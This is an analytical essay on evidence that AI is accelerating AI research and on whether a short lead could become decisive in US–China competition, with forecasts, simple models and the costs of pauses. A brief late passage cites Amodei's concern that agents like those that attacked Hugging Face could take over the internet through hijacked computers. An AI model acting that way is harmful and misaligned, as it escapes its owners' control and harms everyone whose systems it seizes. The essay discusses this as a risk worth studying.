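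A threshold based on expectations is useful because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted on November 2 that it had once recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. But the company did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to sound confident about its progress and a legal reason to warn investors about the risks. The statement is therefore useful evidence of what Anthropic believes but weak evidence that the belief is right.

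In the summer, observed acceleration was already close to the policy's threshold, a factor of two. Anthropic's August risk report put it below that level, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated that the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for the policy but very little for a forecast, which depends much more on whether the pace is still rising.

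### From faster programming to faster research

Studies of programmers have found less benefit from AI, partly because the studies are older. In METR's trial with the tools of early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. When METR (2026) collected new data with later tools, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The new data probably understate the benefit, because many participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Trials that require people to work without AI become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

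Measures of output, by contrast, can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in its production of code by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this implies researchers had become more than twice as productive, but not eight times, and some of his colleagues disagree even with that. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time writing code and half planning experiments, and each result needs a fixed amount of both. Even instant code would only double her results. If she produces eight times as much code, she may be using some of it in place of planning, perhaps by testing many ideas instead of choosing one carefully, or much of the code may be worth little.

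Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction. She starts from METR's finding and asks how much faster researchers must be working. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms:

*pace of progress = contribution of computing power + contribution of better algorithms*

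If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

*0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2*

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace with the same computers would take nine times as much labour. She also allows for a smaller improvement in algorithms, which gives a range of four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

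Ten times as much labour is surprisingly large, but Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models. The similar figures offer only limited support for each other. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as providing little evidence, because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. Cotra's estimate is also very uncertain, as she acknowledges. If it is roughly right, laboratories can multiply research labour very quickly, but a tenfold increase only doubles the pace of progress.

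### The revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. METR's figures imply about the same, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%.

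Using several methods, Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Expected date |
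|---|---|
| the group's own model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| growth in the research speed-up from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| trend in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| trend in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

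These dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. The group's own model also predicts a later date than February when an estimate of AI's smaller contribution in May 2026 is added.

The group has changed its mind several times this year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts barely changed in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). By November, the group judged that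 AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These surprises are a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously. But METR's assessment influenced the AI Futures Project's latest revision more than any other single factor, so better public evidence could change the forecast again.

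### Whether the acceleration can continue

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details. People who doubt that the acceleration will last point to computing power, which AI can't copy as easily as it can copy itself. A computer that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both the computing power used for training and the number of human staff to slow. Some experiments also take weeks, however clever their designer is.

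People who expect further acceleration reply that better algorithms partly make up for scarce computers. If a better algorithm halves the computing power an AI needs, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. It may also be able to learn as much from smaller experiments.

Which side is right depends largely on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and takes six months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, which doubles the number of AI researchers. The table shows how long the first three doublings would take if the company bought no more computers.

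| Work needed for each new doubling, relative to the last | If only labour matters | If labour and experiments matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6, 3.6 and 2.2 months | 6, 5.1 and 4.3 months |
| 1.5 times | 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months | 6, 6.4 and 6.8 months |
| 2.5 times | 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months | 6, 10.6 and 18.8 months |

In the middle row, progress accelerates if only labour matters but slows down if researchers also need computers for experiments and the stock of computers is fixed. A modest disagreement about experiments can therefore lead one person to expect an explosion and another to expect progress to level off. Buying more computers would shorten all these times, but a company can't double its data centres every few months.

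More AI labour is also of limited use if the AI chooses poor experiments, and METR rated even Claude Opus 5.5 as only borderline at designing evaluations. Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so it may take a while to notice a change in the trend.

Companies or governments could also decide to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and wrote that self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". But a laboratory that expects to lose to its rivals without self-improvement will find it hard to stop on its own.

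### How a six-month lead can grow

Suppose two laboratories each gain 10 points a year on some measure of capability, and the leader is six months, or 5 points, ahead. At a certain level, AI becomes good enough to double the pace of research. The leader reaches that level first and begins to gain 20 points a year. Over the next six months it gains 10 points, while the follower gains 5 and reaches the same level. Both then gain 20 points a year. The leader is still six months ahead, but its lead has grown from 5 points to 10.

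The result depends on when each laboratory speeds up. The table shows the position two years after the leader doubles its pace. The last column gives the imitation lag if the follower continues at its current pace.

| Who doubles the pace | Capability gap | Imitation lag |
|---|---|---|
| neither laboratory | 5 points | 6 months |
| both on the same day | 5 points | 3 months |
| each on reaching the same level | 10 points | 6 months |
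| only the leader | 25 points | 2.5 years |

If the leading laboratory sold its best model to everyone, including the follower, both might speed up on the same day, and the lead would shrink from six months to three. A leader that keeps its best model for its own research preserves the six-month lead or even extends it, but gives up the money it could have earned from customers. Unreleased models may therefore matter more to the race between laboratories than the products the public compares.

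If AI progress keeps accelerating, a constant six-month lead becomes a wider gap in capability, because the gap equals what the leader gained in the last six months. When the leader gains 20, 40 and then 80 points a year, the gap is 10, 20 and then 40 points. The points are arbitrary units, and twice as many need not make an AI twice as useful or its owner's country twice as strong.

The case in which only the leader speeds up is probably the hardest to sustain for two years. A follower can hire the leader's staff, study its products, avoid approaches that failed, or steal its technology. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably obtain the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic evidently believes that knowledge alone would help its rivals, since it redacted METR's evidence for that reason. But copying takes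 time, and the leader's AI researchers would keep working in the meantime.

There is little public evidence on whether laboratories are speeding up equally. METR's lower estimate for all developers is consistent with a widening gap between Anthropic and the rest, but also with METR's own two explanations, which concern only how well the index measures progress.

Sarma and colleagues consider AI speeding up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They want laboratories to measure this in a standard way, but expect that laboratories will be reluctant to share the results with competitors. Governments may therefore not learn that a lead is growing until after it has grown.

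### Sudden effects with slow diffusion

Faster AI research would not by itself speed up diffusion, but economic effects could follow quickly if the new models removed the obstacles to diffusion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, considered a threefold acceleration in AI progress and suggested that its effects could spread rapidly to other parts of the economy. The study treated an unprecedented rise in world energy use as one sign of this spread. That is a demanding test, because a laboratory can improve its algorithms without building anything, while doubling the economy's output would require many more power stations.

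Narayanan and Kapoor now concede that self-improvement could have some sudden effects even if diffusion stays slow. These could come first in computer security, since attackers need not wait for firms to reorganise.

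## When holding the most advanced AI would be decisive

A government with the most capable AI might gain an advantage over its rivals before its own economy had changed much. People often call such an advantage decisive, but they use the word to mean three different things.

The extra profit from a better product lasts until rivals match it. The company with the best coding model, for example, can charge more for it for a few months. According to the newsletter Interconnects, costs fall steeply once an open model can do a task. But the best proprietary models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so their owners can keep finding new sources of profit.

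A lasting economic lead survives after rivals have equally good AI, because the leader used its head start to win customers, build factories or train people. Rivals can still catch up, as the United States did with Britain, but it takes years or decades.

A lead is decisive in the strict sense only if its holder can use it to reach a position that rivals can't reverse, even once their AI is just as good. The leader might, for example, destroy a rival's ability to fight back or permanently stop it from building advanced AI. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says many in Washington expect a "decisive strategic advantage", which it describes as a durable, possibly permanent lead. That wording covers both a lasting economic lead and an irreversible position, which need separate evidence.

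To reach an irreversible position, the leader has to act before its rivals catch up:

*time needed to use the lead < imitation lag*

Graylin points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The United States did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so even this monopoly was not decisive.

### The marathon and the sprint

Jeffrey Ding describes the competition between the United States and China as a "diffusion marathon". In a South China Morning Post interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he said he expects the winner to be the country that embeds AI best in its economy over decades. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. National security circles imagine a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country introduces AGI.

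Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps.

| Camp | What they expect | What the United States should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI soon, with self-reinforcing and probably permanent gains for the first country to have it | build huge data centres for training, hoard chips, and delay or cancel new fighters and submarines if necessary |
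| Marathoners | large but uneven improvements, one sector at a time | spread AI, control costs, build smaller data centres near users and work with allies |
| Skeptics | AGI decades away, if it comes at all | avoid overbuilding and buy more ships and missiles |

Webster recommended the marathoners' approach for the time being because it is the easiest to scale up or down and because, in August 2025, he thought AGI was unlikely in the near term. The approach's flexibility is still a reason to choose it, but faster progress in AI research has weakened the argument that AGI is unlikely soon.

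These camps combine beliefs that need not go together. Someone could expect AGI in 2027 and still think being first will matter little, because rivals will copy it within months. Webster also counts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as skeptics, although they draw on Ding's work and share his emphasis on diffusion.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues in detail that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. It considers the capability of the best models more important to the competition than adoption at home, sales of AI abroad, or political stability during the economic transition. But it rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line, and it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using AI more widely.

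That concession brings Anthropic closer to Ding than the words "sprint" and "marathon" suggest. In one of the paper's two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the United States sets the terms. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Ding and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about how long the lead could be and how much AI will improve during it.

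Anthropic would profit from tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race and benefit from it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that there is a race. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of government policy. Even so, a country can quickly copy the most capable models without first trying to build them.

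### When a six-month lead is worth more than wider use

A simple model shows how the two views can both be right under different conditions. Suppose that the leader's AI is six months ahead, but the follower uses AI twice as widely. Each country's benefit is the value of its AI's capability multiplied by how widely it uses AI. The lead then multiplies the leader's benefit by:

*value of the lead = 2^(length of the lead ÷ doubling time)*

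The doubling time is how long it takes for the value of the best AI's capability to double.

| Value of capability doubles every | Value of a six-month lead | Who benefits more |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.19 | the follower |
| 12 months | 1.41 | the follower |
| 6 months | 2 | neither |
| 3 months | 4 | the leader |
| 2 months | 8 | the leader |

If the follower uses AI twice as widely, the two countries benefit equally when the value of AI doubles over the length of the lead. A three-month lead therefore outweighs wider use only if value doubles in less than three months, while a two-year lead does so if value doubles in less than two years. This explains how Anthropic can worry about Chinese adoption in one scenario and not in the other. If the follower used AI four times as widely, value would have to double in half the length of the lead for the leader to benefit equally.

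Nobody has directly measured how long the value of AI capability takes to double. The length of tasks that AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, but a task twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much. The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues offers another rough guide. In it, AI's share of all tasks doubles about every nine and a half months. If value rises in proportion, a six-month lead multiplies it by 1.55, which is less than the follower gains from using AI twice as widely. Part of the rise in that scenario comes from wider use, so the value of capability alone would double more slowly. The follower could therefore come out ahead even if the economy changed very fast.

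However, China may not be using AI more widely than the United States. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, but Ding judged that the United States was better placed to spread AI. If he is right, the United States has both the more advanced AI and the better position to spread it, so it gains more than China whatever the doubling time.

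The model also assumes that the value of AI capability keeps growing at a steady rate. Suppose that value doubles every two months until the leader reaches a ceiling, when the leader is getting four times as much from AI as the follower. If the follower's value keeps doubling, it catches up four months later and is getting twice as much as the leader two months after that. Even a lead worth a factor of eight can therefore bring only a temporary profit.

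Some capabilities have no value until they pass a threshold. AI that can almost break into a well-defended military network is useless for that purpose, however widely a country uses it. If the leading country's AI passes the threshold six months before its rival's, what that country can do in those six months matters much more than the average doubling time.

### Five conditions for a decisive lead

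For the lead to be decisive, five conditions have to hold together:

1. AI improves rapidly, so that a short lead means a large difference in capability.
2. Rivals need a long time to imitate the leader's AI.
3. The leader withholds its best models from its rivals.
4. The leader has enough computing power to run those models on a large scale.
5. The leader can turn capability into power without waiting for wide adoption.

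AI capabilities are improving rapidly. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph that also shows acceleration. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that the graph covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and shows remarkable gains over the past year or so. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) relies mainly on METR's assessment and suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows down. But American productivity growth is still close to its long-run average. A six-month lead may therefore already be large in mathematics or hacking but small in most of the economy.

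### How quickly rivals catch up

The best public evidence on imitation concerns open-weight models, whose parameters are published for anyone to download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched or exceeded the score of each major open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates.

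| Source | What it compares | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | overall capability | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | overall capability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Epoch AI | reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 |
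| Raschka | best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | December 2026 |

Lags of this kind grow by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. A lag of a few months can still be noticeable, since Epoch AI found that the average gap in the first months of 2026 was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

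It is hard to say whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from three months to four, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days was shorter than any of the four other lags at release that Raschka gives, which range from 71 to 175 days. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. (Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one.)

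The lag of open-weight models is an imperfect measure of China's lag. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models private, so China may be closer than the table suggests. But Raschka notes that American companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case China may be further behind. Graylin put the gap between the two countries at 2–3 months in 2026, down from 12–14 months. In a November passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that leading American companies were "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models".

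Even the top of that range is a quarter of the time the Soviet Union needed to match the American bomb. Anthropic's goal of a 12 to 24 month lead would break with recent experience. The company thinks this is achievable if the government closes the gaps in export controls and stops large-scale distillation, but it does not show how much of China's progress depended on those gaps or on distillation. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of that progress, since about half of the world's AI researchers come from China.

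### Withholding models and running them

Companies and governments have begun to withhold models, though so far only partially or briefly. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners. In June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

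One company achieves little by withholding a model if a competitor sells something similar. Graylin cites tests in which the publicly available GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos at cybersecurity, and reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. Withholding a model from foreign rivals also hinders diffusion, because it often means withholding it from most domestic firms too. Foreign customers may meanwhile choose something else. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open alternatives.

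The United States comes closest to meeting the condition on computing power. Anthropic cites a projection that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If China then stole the best American model, it could run only about an eleventh as many copies as the United States could.

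But the advantage in running any one model fades as AI becomes cheaper to run. Webster reports that the cost of running AI at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in the 23 months to October 2024, or halved about every three months. At that rate, a country with an eleventh of the leader's computing power could run as many copies of an equally capable model about ten months later. China might take longer, because part of the fall may have come from cheaper chips that it can't buy. But Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres, and smugglers bring others into the country.

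Computing power gives a leader its greatest advantage while a capability is new. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware caught up with the performance of the best models within a year.

### Turning capability into power

Anthropic thinks that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or directing drone swarms, the government that controls the model could put that ability to military use "in weeks, not years".

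Graylin's evidence suggests peacetime procedures take much longer. Approving an AI model for secret American military work can take over 12 months, and US forces reportedly planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If approval takes a year and rivals catch up in six months, the rivals will have an equally good model before the leader's forces can use their own. Graylin adds that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, which would favour the follower. A government that expected a decisive advantage could waive its rules, but it would then rely on a weapon it had hardly tested.

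Cyberattacks need less preparation, and defenders can benefit from a lead too. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. But countries that are behind can attack with older models. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A country that leads in AI is therefore still vulnerable to rivals six months behind unless it repairs its own software first.

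Even a very successful cyberattack might not be decisive. The victim could repair its power grid, and a country with nuclear weapons could retaliate at once. To reach an irreversible position, the leader in AI would also have to prevent retaliation, and nobody has publicly shown that AI can do that. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

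Sprinters can reply that the advantage need not stay marginal, because a constant lead in time becomes a wider gap in capability as progress accelerates. This is reasonable, but the case for a decisive lead then depends on events that have not happened yet. The lead would have to keep growing until the AI could do something far beyond what it can do now, and rivals would have to fail to copy it in the meantime.

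The leader would also have to keep control of its AI. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to control AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. The agents' owner would not share in the power they had gained without wide adoption.

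### What a pause costs on each view

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training to make almost no difference to the pace of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

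Another of Anthropic's measures could have a larger effect if the company keeps it up. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Using the same model as Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

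The table gives rough estimates, from the lead-versus-adoption model, of how much of the value of its AI's capability a country would lose at any moment because of such delays.

| Delay | Value doubles every 24 months | Value doubles every 6 months | Value doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 6 weeks | 4% | 15% | 38% |
| 126 days | 11% | 38% | 76% |

If those who see AI competition as a marathon are right, even a delay of 126 days does little harm. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures success in the long race by AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that spends four months preventing a serious accident could come out ahead.

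If the sprinters are right, the leader could lose its position through the same delay. The delay would be longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag but shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the upper range of the American lead. The comparison is rough, because followers that learn from American models would also slow down if those models came out later. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, Anthropic may fall behind while the United States stays roughly where it was.

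Rapid progress makes a delay more damaging, but it also leaves less time to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

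On every estimate, the lead is long enough for the precautions Anthropic has taken so far, which take a few days or weeks. The year or two Amodei hopes for would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

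Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would give priority to measures that prevent a strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

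A limit that everyone observed would slow the leader without reducing the number of months it was ahead. Pachocki has proposed basing common limits partly on how well models predict text. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that developers could get around such a measure. Cheating would do the others little harm if AI's value doubled every two years. If it doubled every two months, a laboratory that secretly ignored the limit for six months could make its AI eight times as valuable.
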